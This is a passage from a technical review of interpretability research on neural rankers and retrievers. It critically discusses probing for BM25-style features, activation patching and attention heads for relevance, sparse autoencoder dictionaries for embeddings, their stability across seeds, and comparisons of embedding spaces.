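| Variance of TF·IDF | How much term frequency times IDF varies over the query words | Above 0.85 in RankLlama 7B, with larger differences between rankers |
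| Sum of normalised term frequency | As above, but added up over the query words | Near zero in all four |
| Maximum term frequency | Occurrences of the most frequent query word | Below 0.1 in the last layer of RankLlama 7B, somewhat higher in the Pythia ranker |
| BM25 | The complete score | No discernible signal |

In RankLlama 7B, the fits for the features in the first three rows rose from the first layer to the last. The comparison between rankers uses each feature's best layer, so it shows that the same information is available in each model, but not necessarily at the same depth. The four rankers also share their training data, and three of them come from the Llama family. Probing the base models would show whether fine-tuning for ranking created these signals. Choi and colleagues found that BERT encodes IDF even without ranking training.

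Some of the negative results look odd, because the sum and mean of the query words' normalised frequencies are closely linked, yet the probe fits one at above 0.85 and the other hardly at all. If three query words occur twice, once and not at all in a 50-word passage, their normalised frequencies are 0.04, 0.02 and 0, with a sum of 0.06 and a mean of 0.02. The sum is three times the mean for every three-word query, so a probe that recovers one must recover the other. Queries of different lengths weaken this link, but they shouldn't produce such a large gap. The gap may come from the fitting or from the samples, since each feature had its own sample of pairs, balanced over the feature's values. A negative $R^2$ only means that the probe predicts new pairs worse than the average does. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret it as a negative correlation between a feature and the neurons, but a strong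 negative correlation would produce a high $R^2$, because a probe can give a neuron a negative weight.

Good fits for combined features add little to the evidence from the individual features. The researchers could recover the sum of the covered-term ratio, the mean normalised frequency and the TF·IDF variance, and also the square and cube of that sum. They suggest that the ranker has learned some power of it. But if linear probes recover three features, adding the probes together recovers their sum. A straight line also fits powers well over a limited range. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it explains 94 per cent of the variation in their squares and 84 per cent in their cubes.

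The probes gave similar results on MS MARCO, scientific papers and StackOverflow questions for every ranker except RankLlama 13B. For that model, they recovered passage length and the sum of term frequencies on MS MARCO but not on the new data. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the ranker overfitted during fine-tuning, but the probe may have overfitted instead. The researchers describe splitting the query-passage pairs at random but don't mention grouping them by query, so passages for the same query may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

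They also checked whether ranking depends on the neurons that the probes selected. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much the last-layer neurons with fits above 0.85 contributed to nDCG. These groups reached the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 cases for RankLlama 7B and in 84 for the 13B version. This is evidence that the neurons play a role in ranking, but a neuron can affect the ranking through something other than the feature it correlates with.

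### Why a missing BM25 signal doesn't rule out a BM25-like circuit

Lu and colleagues' account of MiniLM as a "semantic BM25" is compatible with the failure to find BM25 in RankLlama, because a ranker can contain BM25's parts and combine them without representing the BM25 score in a form this probe could detect.

Computing BM25 requires combining each word's count with that word's IDF. For example, in the query "average snowfall", "average" might have an IDF of 2.2 and "snowfall" an IDF of 6.9. If one average-length passage contains "snowfall" three times and "average" once, and another has the counts reversed, both cover the whole query and have the same mean term frequency. But with $k_1=1.2$, their BM25 scores are 13.0 and 10.4, so the coverage and mean-frequency features that the probes found don't determine the score.

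Averaging over tokens could also hide RankLlama's combined matching score from a linear probe. In MiniLM's proposed circuit, the matching signals stay at separate query words until [CLS] collects them in layer 10. If RankLlama collects them at its last token, that token contributes only one hundredth of the average vector in a 100-token input, and variation at the other 99 could obscure it. Probing the last token alone would avoid this problem.

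The probe's target also differed from a normal search engine's BM25 score, because Chowdhury and colleagues calculated IDF from only the 100 passages retrieved for each query. BM25 selected those passages, so most query words occur in many of them. A word found in 90 of the 100 has an IDF of $\ln(10.5/90.5)=-2.15$ under the formula given earlier, however rare it is in MS MARCO. Some implementations replace negative values, but the weights still don't reflect the whole collection. This difference can't fully explain the missing signal if the same IDF values were used to calculate the TF·IDF variance, which the probe did recover.

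Finally, a semantic variant of BM25 need not produce the same scores as BM25. MiniLM's scores correlate weakly with BM25's in Lu and colleagues' MS MARCO data, so a probe that recovered only MiniLM's scores, even perfectly, would explain just 18 per cent of the variation in BM25. The missing signal in RankLlama is therefore compatible with a BM25-like circuit, but it is not evidence for one.

### Relevance at the last token

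In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) probed for relevance as human assessors judge it, rather than for classical features. They prompted six instruction-tuned 4- to 9-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Llama, Aya and Gemma families to judge query-passage pairs. They then trained linear probes on the last token's residual stream at each layer, keeping all passages for a query in the same data split.

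Relevance was hard to decode in the early layers and easiest in the middle-to-late ones. The choice of token partly explains this pattern. The last token of a fixed prompt is the same for every pair, so its vector can reflect relevance only after attention has brought in information from other tokens. The early layers may already represent relevance at those other tokens.

In several models, the probes agreed with the human judgements at least as well as the models' own answers did. Bernardelle and colleagues describe this as a separation between what a model represents and what it expresses. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they learn the cutoff between relevant and non-relevant from human labels. In a multilingual test where half the pairs were relevant, Aya labelled 95 per cent of them relevant, so its accuracy could hardly exceed 55 per cent even if it ordered the pairs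 well. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to fit a threshold for the models' "yes" and "no" logits. Probes trained in one language also worked in others, but less well than probes trained in those languages.

### Patching a relevance judgement

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) used activation patching on models not fine-tuned for ranking in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* They ran most of the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and repeated the layer-level tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The model judges whether a document answers the query in the pointwise prompt, and whether the first of two documents is more relevant in the pairwise prompt. Both prompts put the documents before the query and the instruction, and require a "yes" or "no" answer.

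For each of 100 MS MARCO queries, the researchers took one relevant and one non-relevant document from BM25's top 100 and shortened the longer one to match the other's length. The two inputs contain different documents in the pointwise test, and the same two documents in opposite orders in the pairwise test. They patched values from the "yes" input into the "no" input and measured how much of the gap in the yes-minus-no logit each patch closed. Unlike a diagnostic pair for TFC1, these inputs differ in almost every word of the document, so a large effect doesn't show which difference a component carries.

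Liu and colleagues describe three stages. Patching has the largest effect at the document and query tokens in the early layers, and at the instruction tokens in the middle layers. From about layer 15 of 32, the effect is concentrated at the last token, where patching the attention output of layer 15 closes 35 per cent of the gap with the pointwise prompt.

As in the TAS-B experiments, the model's design guarantees the start and end of this sequence. It doesn't fix the point at which the last token takes over, and it doesn't guarantee the route through the instruction tokens, because the last token could attend to the documents directly. Qwen and Mistral showed a similar progression, but with strong effects at the document tokens in layer 0 and weaker ones at the query tokens. Llama's pattern also recurred on Natural Questions.

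In Llama, two heads had by far the largest effects at the last token. Head 31.1, in the final layer, directly raises the logit of "yes" or "no". Head 15.4 doesn't promote either word, and Liu and colleagues think that later layers process its output further. At the query tokens, heads 8.11, 10.1 and 10.2 had the largest effects, though even the strongest closed only about a tenth of the gap. Patching only their attention from the query to the document also changed the answer, which suggests that they compare the two texts. Heads 8.11 and 10.2 attended more strongly to relevant documents, as the matching heads in BERT-family models do. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether these heads link identical or similar words, so they are only candidates for the same role.

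The researchers then mean-ablated selected heads. They measured relevance judgement by F1, treating a score of 0.5 as guessing, and reranking by nDCG@10 on BM25's top 20 results for the 2019 TREC queries.

| Heads ablated | Judgement, pointwise | Judgement, pairwise | Reranking, pointwise | Reranking, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
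| Top 20 at document tokens | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at query tokens | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at instruction tokens | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Removing fewer than a tenth of the heads thus reduces relevance judgement to chance and reranking to about the quality of BM25's original order, 0.51. Removing random heads does almost no harm, so the selected heads do matter. But the heads at the last token account for much of the loss, and some of them may only turn a judgement the model has already made into an output word. Probing the instruction tokens after removing the last-token heads could test this by showing whether relevance can still be decoded there. Removing the heads at the document tokens barely reduces performance, perhaps because other heads carry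 the same information.

### Do pointwise and pairwise judgements use the same components?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two prompts share a general mechanism for relevance. They ranked the layers by patching effect under each prompt and compared the rankings with *rank-biased overlap*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the lists. For attention, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at every token group except the documents. For the feed-forward layers, it approached 0.8 at the last token and was lower elsewhere.

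With the setting used, two rankings that agree only on the top-ranked layer have an overlap of about 0.52, so values just above 0.5 may mean little more than a shared top layer. Random orders of 32 layers would average about 0.10, so the agreement is above chance. However, it is only agreement about layers, and two prompts could have their largest effect in the same layer through different heads.

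The ablations offer some support, since both kinds of judgement fail when all four groups of heads are removed. The shared answer format also contributes. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to answer "document A" or "document B" instead in a pilot experiment, the early layers behaved much as before, but the effects at the last token changed considerably in the later layers. The way the model processes the query and documents therefore seems to carry over between prompts better than the heads that produce the answer, such as head 31.1.

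### Ranking by attention alone

*In-context reranking* (ICR) ranks passages without asking the model for an answer. The prompt contains all the passages followed by the query, and a passage's score is the attention it receives from the query tokens. For head $h$, the score is

$$s_h(q,d)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{j\in d}A^{h}_{t,j}$$

ICR scores each passage by adding up the attention it receives from the query tokens across all heads and layers. It then subtracts the total for the content-free query "N/A", to remove attention the passage gets regardless of the query. Two runs of the model are enough to rank the whole list. Because each query token's attention weights sum to one over the prompt, a passage's score depends on which other passages are in the list.

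Later methods keep only some heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, choose the heads that give the most attention to relevant passages, which they call QR heads. They use 16 heads in models below 10 billion parameters and 32 in Llama 3.1 70B, or about 1 to 2 per cent. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, also penalise attention to non-relevant passages. Their score for a head is

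$$S(h)=\frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_h(d_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where $d^+$ is the relevant passage, the $d_i^-$ are the others, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score separates them. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant passage and 0.40 to a distractor, while another gives 0.20 and 0.05. The QR method prefers the first head. With $\tau=0.1$, the contrastive scores are 0.27 and 0.82, so Tran and colleagues' method prefers the second.

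The contrastive method needs only eight heads. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over 15 BEIR datasets when each method reranks 40 passages. The search system that supplied the passages scored 0.491 before reranking.

| Model | All heads (ICR) | 8 QR heads | 8 contrastive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.479 | 0.489 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
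| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

On Natural Questions, ranking quality was highest with nine contrastive heads in Mistral and four in Llama, and adding weaker heads often lowered it. A few heads are therefore enough to rank at least as well as all of them, although the gain over the first-stage ranking is only two to three points.

### Where the retrieval heads are and whether they transfer

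Chen, Zhuang and colleagues ranked passages using the attention of one layer at a time in five models. Ranking quality rose towards the middle layers and then fell. It peaked at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, and 18 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, but at layer 10 of 28 in Qwen3 0.6B. They then kept four layers around each peak, chosen on TREC queries, and tested them on nine BEIR datasets. The average score rose in the four larger models, for example from 0.447 to 0.471 in Qwen3 8B, but fell slightly in the smallest. They call the pattern universal, although the smallest model's chosen layers did not transfer well to other domains.

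Tran and colleagues also report that their contrastive heads lie in the middle layers, but the two studies agree only roughly. In Llama, the eight heads are in layers 8, 13 and 14, all outside the range of layers 15 to 18 that Chen, Zhuang and colleagues selected. In Mistral, four of the eight lie within the selected range. A layer's total combines 32 heads, so a layer with many fairly good heads can do better than one with a few excellent heads and many noisy ones.

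Two different methods picked out head 8.11 of Llama 3.1 8B, assuming that both papers count layers from zero. It is among Tran and colleagues' eight heads and among the five that Liu and colleagues singled out by patching. Eight heads drawn at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of those five. The two studies used different prompts and tasks, so the overlap is a good reason to examine head 8.11 more closely.

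Within a model, heads selected on one dataset also work well on others. When Tran and colleagues repeated the selection with biomedical, scientific, financial or fact-checking data, each set shared at least six of its eight heads with the others, and the BEIR average changed by at most 0.003. Zhang and colleagues selected heads in Llama using 70 questions about long chat histories. On shuffled BEIR passages, these heads ranked almost as well as heads selected using Natural Questions (0.471 versus 0.475).

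Although average results were good, reranking with Llama's contrastive heads made the first-stage order worse on several datasets, including Quora, which tests finding duplicate questions, and Climate-FEVER, which covers claims about climate. Tran and colleagues attribute such failures partly to their use of one instruction for every task. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) argues that any fixed set of heads can be suboptimal because the useful heads differ between queries. *ReAttn* (2026) identifies lexical bias as another limit of attention-based reranking, so some of these heads may respond more to shared words than to relevance.

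Which heads are selected also depends on the selection rule. Within the same Llama model, only three of the eight QR heads are among the eight contrastive heads, although the two rules share 27 of their top 32. The selection procedure transfers between models, but researchers have to select the heads anew for each one. The recurring result is that a few heads near the middle of the network attend more to relevant passages.

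### Does the model use these heads?

ICR and its variants use attention as the ranking score, so good results show that the attention heads carry information about relevance, but not that the model's own answer depends on them.

Tran and colleagues removed the last half of the layers from Llama and Mistral and found almost no loss in ranking quality, which they take as evidence that later layers contribute little to reranking. But in Llama, all eight selected heads come before layer 16, so removing later layers cannot change their attention weights or the scores computed from them. Liu and colleagues did find strong effects in Llama's later layers, including from head 31.1, when the model has to answer "yes" or "no".

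Zhang and colleagues provide causal evidence, but on a different task. They disabled the top 32 QR heads in Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model to find a short fact hidden in a long text. The model failed almost completely, whereas disabling 32 heads chosen for copying text did much less harm. The model therefore needs the QR heads to retrieve information from its prompt. To test whether it also needs them to rank, one could disable the same heads while it writes a listwise ranking and compare the effect with that of disabling random heads from the same layers.

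### Models that generate document identifiers

In *generative retrieval*, a model receives only the query and outputs the identifier of a document that it memorised during training. Reusch and Belinkov (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, studied versions of T5-large, whose encoder processes the query and whose 24-layer decoder produces the identifier. When they replaced the encoder with one that had never trained on ten of the documents, the model still ranked seven or eight of the ten first for their queries, so the decoder must hold much of the knowledge about documents. In decoder layers 0 to 6, feed-forward layers prepare the residual stream similarly for every query. In layers 7 to 17, attention to the encoder brings in information about the query, and in layers 18 to 23, feed-forward layers use it to promote the right identifier. The models kept 78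 to 94 per cent of their original rate of correct first results when only the parts that seemed essential, a third of the total, were left active. The three stages resemble those in Llama only loosely, because the input contains no document text for attention heads to match with the query words.

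## Do separately trained retrieval embeddings contain the same features?

Researchers decided in advance to look for most of the features discussed so far, such as an extra query word or a BM25 score. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a retriever's vectors, and researchers then read the texts that activate each entry to work out what it represents. Several teams have built such dictionaries for retrievers and kept most of the ranking quality. It is much less clear whether autoencoders trained on two different retrievers, or twice on the same one, would learn the same entries.

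### How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns each text into one vector. For an embedding $x$, an autoencoder of this kind computes

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b_d$$

The encoder computes an activation for each dictionary entry. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation $z_i$ by its entry's direction $w_i$, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, and O'Neill and colleagues add a smaller term that encourages unused entries to activate again.

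Suppose the passage about thirty inches of snow has the embedding $(2.1, 1.3, 0.3)$, and a tiny dictionary has five entries:

| Entry | Direction | Encoder output | Activation with $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| New York | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Measurements | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skiing | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Baseball | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 | 0 |

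If $b_d$ is zero, the three active entries add up to $(2.0, 1.3, 0.4)$, with a squared error of 0.02. For the query vector $(1, 1, 0)$, the original passage scores 3.4. "Snow" contributes 2.0 of this, "New York" 1.0 and "Measurements" 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 comes from the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder perfectly reconstructed a competing passage with a score of 3.35, that passage would overtake this one. A small squared error therefore doesn't guarantee the same ranking, so researchers need to measure retrieval with the reconstructed vectors.

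### How much of the ranking survives

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 entries on the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer-science papers. One language model labelled each entry, and another used the label to predict which other abstracts would activate it. The median correlation between prediction and activation was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science, so most entries have a recognisable topic. The researchers left testing the reconstructed embeddings on a benchmark for later work.

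Two other teams ran such a test. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, used the embedders BGE-base and MiniCPM. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, used the bi-encoders SimLM, TAS-B and GTR-T5, with dictionaries that have 32 times as many entries as the embedding has dimensions (24,576 entries for SimLM). The table gives their results with $k=128$. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage.

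| Retriever | Measure | Original | Reconstructed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | MRR, MS MARCO | 0.361 | 0.346 | 96% |
| MiniCPM | MRR, MS MARCO | 0.377 | 0.354 | 94% |
| SimLM | MRR@10, MS MARCO | 0.411 | 0.371 | 90% |
| SimLM | nDCG@10, TREC 2019 | 0.714 | 0.664 | 93% |
| TAS-B | nDCG@10, TREC 2019 | 0.721 | 0.626 | 87% |
| GTR-T5 | nDCG@10, TREC 2019 | 0.687 | 0.590 | 86% |

The higher shares for BGE-base and MiniCPM don't show that these embedders are easier to decompose, because Kang and colleagues used much larger dictionaries, with up to 194,488 entries. They also added a loss that penalises changes in how a query's scores are distributed over its documents. When they ranked BGE passages by the sparse activations alone, this loss raised the MRR from 0.276 to 0.331. But it makes the results harder to interpret, because the dictionary then reflects the ranking objective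 as well as the structure of the original embeddings. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to medical search, also with an added contrastive loss, and tests the features on collections outside the training data.

Park and colleagues found that a dictionary that preserves more of the ranking can be harder to interpret. They gave a language model nine passages that strongly activate an entry and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the intruder. For SimLM, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved the reconstructed nDCG@10 from 0.589 to 0.664, but lowered the accuracy on this test from 86 to 76 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent. At both settings, the entries were much easier to interpret than SimLM's own 768 coordinates, which gave 46 per cent.

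In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) decomposed each token's vector instead of one vector per text. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 entries, with 16 active per token, on general web text. To rank passages, they summed each entry's activations over a text, took the square root and applied BM25, treating dictionary entries as words. The table compares the average nDCG@10 of this method and each retriever's usual scoring on 15 BEIR datasets.

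| Model | Usual scoring | BM25 over dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (bi-encoder) | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic (bi-encoder) | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT without retrieval training | – | 0.245 |

BM25 over ordinary words scored 0.419, so ordinary words make a better vocabulary than the entries from plain BERT but a worse one than the entries from any of the three retrievers. Clavié and colleagues conclude that retrieval training puts the necessary information into the vectors. About a third of the entries they classified respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", and a tenth to a narrow meaning, such as buying or purchasing. The rest respond to broad topics.

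In all three studies, a few entries are active in very many texts and most are active in few, roughly as with words in natural language. Park and colleagues found that the most frequent entries were abstract and uninformative. When they scored the entries with a BM25-style formula instead of a dot product, MRR@10 with $k=32$ rose from 0.274 to 0.343. However, two dictionaries can share this frequency pattern without containing the same features, just as English and Finnish both have a few very common words and many rare ones but share little vocabulary.

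### What steering can establish

Researchers can also change an activation and see which documents the retriever returns. O'Neill and colleagues took 50 queries from each field, set one active entry to zero and raised an unrelated one. A language model compared the old and new results and chose, from five options, which features had changed. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the original and edited queries, its answers were about 20 per cent more accurate than when another model rewrote the query in words.

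When Kang and colleagues used BGE to search for "What is the primary focus of a university education?", raising an entry labelled with employment and salaries increased the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Raising an entry about learning and growth increased the matching documents from three to five. Steering this way was less reliable with MiniCPM. For a question about successful rehabilitation, raising an entry about time and duration increased the matching documents from none to five, but raising one about energy and healing left them at none.

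These effects partly follow from the scoring formula. Adding $a\,w$ to a query vector $q$ changes its score with a document $d$ to

$$(q+a\,w)\cdot d=q\cdot d+a\,(w\cdot d)$$

When $a$ is positive, documents that point further along $w$ gain more, whether $w$ is a dictionary entry or a random direction. Successful steering therefore confirms that the label describes the documents along $w$, but not that the retriever treats $w$ as a unit when it processes ordinary queries.

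One of Kang and colleagues' most striking results is weak evidence that rankings depend on particular entries. They took the entry that each query activated most and increased it in the documents already known to be relevant. At the largest setting, the MRR reached a perfect 1.0. But under dot-product scoring, a large enough increase will put the chosen document first if the query points even slightly along that entry's direction. Kang and colleagues call the link between features and retrieval outcomes correlational. A more direct test of how much the ranking depends on an entry would be to remove it from unaltered queries and documents, then compare the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size.

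A dictionary for the final embedding wouldn't explain how the retriever computed a feature. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for each layer of the embedder Qwen-Embed. The reconstructed vectors largely preserve retrieval on MS MARCO, so researchers can follow how added query words change the active dictionary entries from layer to layer.

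### Would a second autoencoder find the same entries?

The main evidence comes from language models, not rankers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same data in the same order, and they differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

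The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their entries. Autoencoders with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared about 30 per cent.

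Training more autoencoders continued to produce new entries. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these entries were easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't show that an entry would appear again with another seed. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the vectors, not as a full list of the features the model uses.

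The overlap depends on the training settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of dictionary entries or the number active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a TopK rule also agreed less than those that penalise the sum of activations to encourage sparsity. Earlier studies had found more than 90 per cent agreement in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the penalty. The lower agreement with TopK matters for retrieval because O'Neill, Kang, Clavié and their colleagues all used that rule, and Park and colleagues used a close variant. Clavié and colleagues trained five seeds for each retriever, but they reported the average retrieval score, and quite different dictionaries could have similar scores.

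Researchers have tried to make the results more stable. Paulo and Belrose cite work that improved TopK autoencoders by training two seeds together and forcing them to align. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ties the encoder and decoder weights of an autoencoder for retrieval embeddings to make training more stable. When training forces two dictionaries to align, their agreement is weaker evidence because it partly reflects the training method. Shared starting weights can also make agreement misleading. Another study matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in the collection it used had started from the same seed, which probably helped produce the matches.

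### Evidence of stability in text embedders

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more optimistic account and test it on text embedders. They assume that a model builds each embedding from a few features in one fixed dictionary of "atomic" features. They prove that if these sparse combinations are varied enough, no other dictionary can reproduce the embeddings exactly with fewer active features per text. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features for some texts. An autoencoder too small to hold the full dictionary should recover the most common features first, and larger autoencoders should keep them.

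They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 90 million texts embedded by Google's gemini-embedding-2 and by llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the 4,096-direction dictionaries, 73 per cent of directions for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Chance alignment can't explain this, because two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of the Gemini embeddings nearly always have a cosine within 0.04 of zero.

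These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. Peng and colleagues looked for the entries of a small dictionary in larger ones, where each entry has more possible matches, and for this count they compared only decoder directions. The small dictionary should also contain the most common features, which should be the most stable under their theory. A dictionary of 131,072 entries could contain many rare features that another training run would miss.

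Peng and colleagues also compared dictionaries of 16,384 entries trained on different data. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the entries matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components, the directions along which a dataset varies most. This is good evidence that some entries don't depend on one training set. However, the range may overstate the agreement, because only two of the ten pairs of training sets were designed to share no datasets. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because those with similar variance can mix with one another when the data change.

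Dictionary size can affect what counts as one feature. In the 4,096-entry Gemini dictionary, a single entry responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, but the largest dictionary has separate entries for them. If two retrievers' dictionaries split such meanings differently, a comparison could show a difference between the retrievers that comes only from the autoencoders.

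The theory doesn't predict that Gemini and Nemotron share their atomic features, because the proofs concern dictionaries for the same representation. The tests of size and training data likewise compare dictionaries for the same embedder.

### Matching entries between two retrievers

Researchers can match entries between unrelated embedders by running both models on the same passages and correlating the activations. Cosine similarity can't match them because the vectors may differ in length. BGE-base vectors have 768 coordinates and MiniCPM vectors have three times as many. Even in two models of equal width, the same coordinate can have unrelated meanings. Correlation avoids both problems because it compares activations passage by passage. If a "snow" entry in one retriever has activations of 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0 on five passages, and an entry in another has 1.4, 1.1, 0, 0 and 0, the correlation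 is 0.995. Peng and colleagues used activation correlations as a second measure within each embedder, and the same calculation would work between embedders.

Kang and colleagues' appendix lists the top five entries for the same queries in both of their embedders, which allows an informal comparison. For "how long is cough in children lasting", both lists include an entry about time and duration. MiniCPM's list also has entries for coughs, children and lungs, while BGE's has a general health entry and one about weather and cold. For "best wr in nfl history", MiniCPM's list has entries for American football and wide receivers, while BGE's has entries for baseball and tennis.

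BGE probably does represent coughs and football. Its reconstructed embeddings keep 96 per cent of the original MRR, which would be hard to achieve if the dictionary regularly lost the subject of the query. The relevant entries may rank below the top five, or BGE's dictionary may spread the subject over several poorly labelled entries. Comparing labels therefore mixes differences between the embedders with differences between their autoencoders and between the language model's descriptions.

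Entries from two retrievers can also have correlated activations without representing the same feature. If every snow passage in the test set also mentions winter, a "snow" entry in one retriever will correlate with a "winter" entry in another. Passages that mention only one of the two would distinguish the entries. Even entries with identical activations may affect the ranking differently. In a dot-product retriever, an active document entry contributes $z_i\,(q\cdot w_i)$ to the score, so it contributes nothing if the query vector has no component along $w_i$. *Xetrieval* (2026) trains one dictionary on both query and document embeddings, which makes it easier to check whether an entry is active in both.

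### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers can compare two embedders without matching individual features. *Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) asks whether the embedders place the same texts near one another. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' embeddings, with one row per text in the same order, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

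where $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. An equivalent method is to make a table of dot products between all pairs of texts for each model, then take the cosine between the two tables. The result runs from 0 to 1.

CKA can compare embedders of different widths. Its score does not change if you rotate either space, rescale all its vectors by the same factor, or shift them all by the same amount. This is useful because none of these changes alters the relative positions of the texts, but it also means that CKA cannot show which coordinates or directions carry a feature.

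CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Suppose two embedders share a topic coordinate with a variance of 9. Each also has a second coordinate with a variance of 1, and the two second coordinates are unrelated to each other and to the topic. The CKA is $9^2/(9^2+1^2)=0.99$. Take 100 passages about snowfall with the same topic value. If the query has a component along the second coordinate, that coordinate alone decides their order, and the two embedders' top tens will share only one passage on average, despite the high CKA.

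Two embedders can also return the same documents and have a low CKA. Suppose one embedder has a single coordinate of variance 1, and a second embedder adds an unrelated coordinate of variance 3. If every query is zero in the added coordinate, the dot products don't change, so both embedders return the same documents. But the CKA of their document embeddings is only $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2}=0.32$. The two measures therefore can't replace each other, and neither identifies a shared feature.

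### Translating one embedding space into another

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger kind of similarity by converting one model's embeddings into another's. The method, vec2vec, uses an adapter for each embedder and a shared network between them. Its training data contains no labelled pairs of two models' embeddings of the same text. The table shows translations from the Granite embedder. "Correct first" is the share of translated vectors that were closest to the target model's embedding of the same text.

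| Target | Method | Average cosine | Correct first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GTR | Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| GTE | Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |

Optimal transport, the baseline, matches the two sets of vectors as wholes with the least total mismatch. For GTE, its average cosine is almost as high as vec2vec's, but it never identifies the right text. This can happen when all of a model's embeddings point in similar directions. If every unit vector has a component of 0.85 along the average direction, a translator that always outputs that direction gets a cosine of 0.85 without distinguishing between texts. The identification rate is therefore far better evidence for vec2vec than the cosine is.

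The result shows that these embedders arrange texts similarly enough for an algorithm to align them without a list of corresponding texts, but they may still rank documents in different orders for the same query. Identifying a text among thousands may require only its subject and a few details, whereas ranking requires distinguishing between many passages on the same subject.

What translation implies for individual features depends on the translator. If a linear map $T$ converts embeddings exactly, then

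$$x=\sum_i z_i w_i\quad\Rightarrow\quad Tx=\sum_i z_i\,(Tw_i)$$

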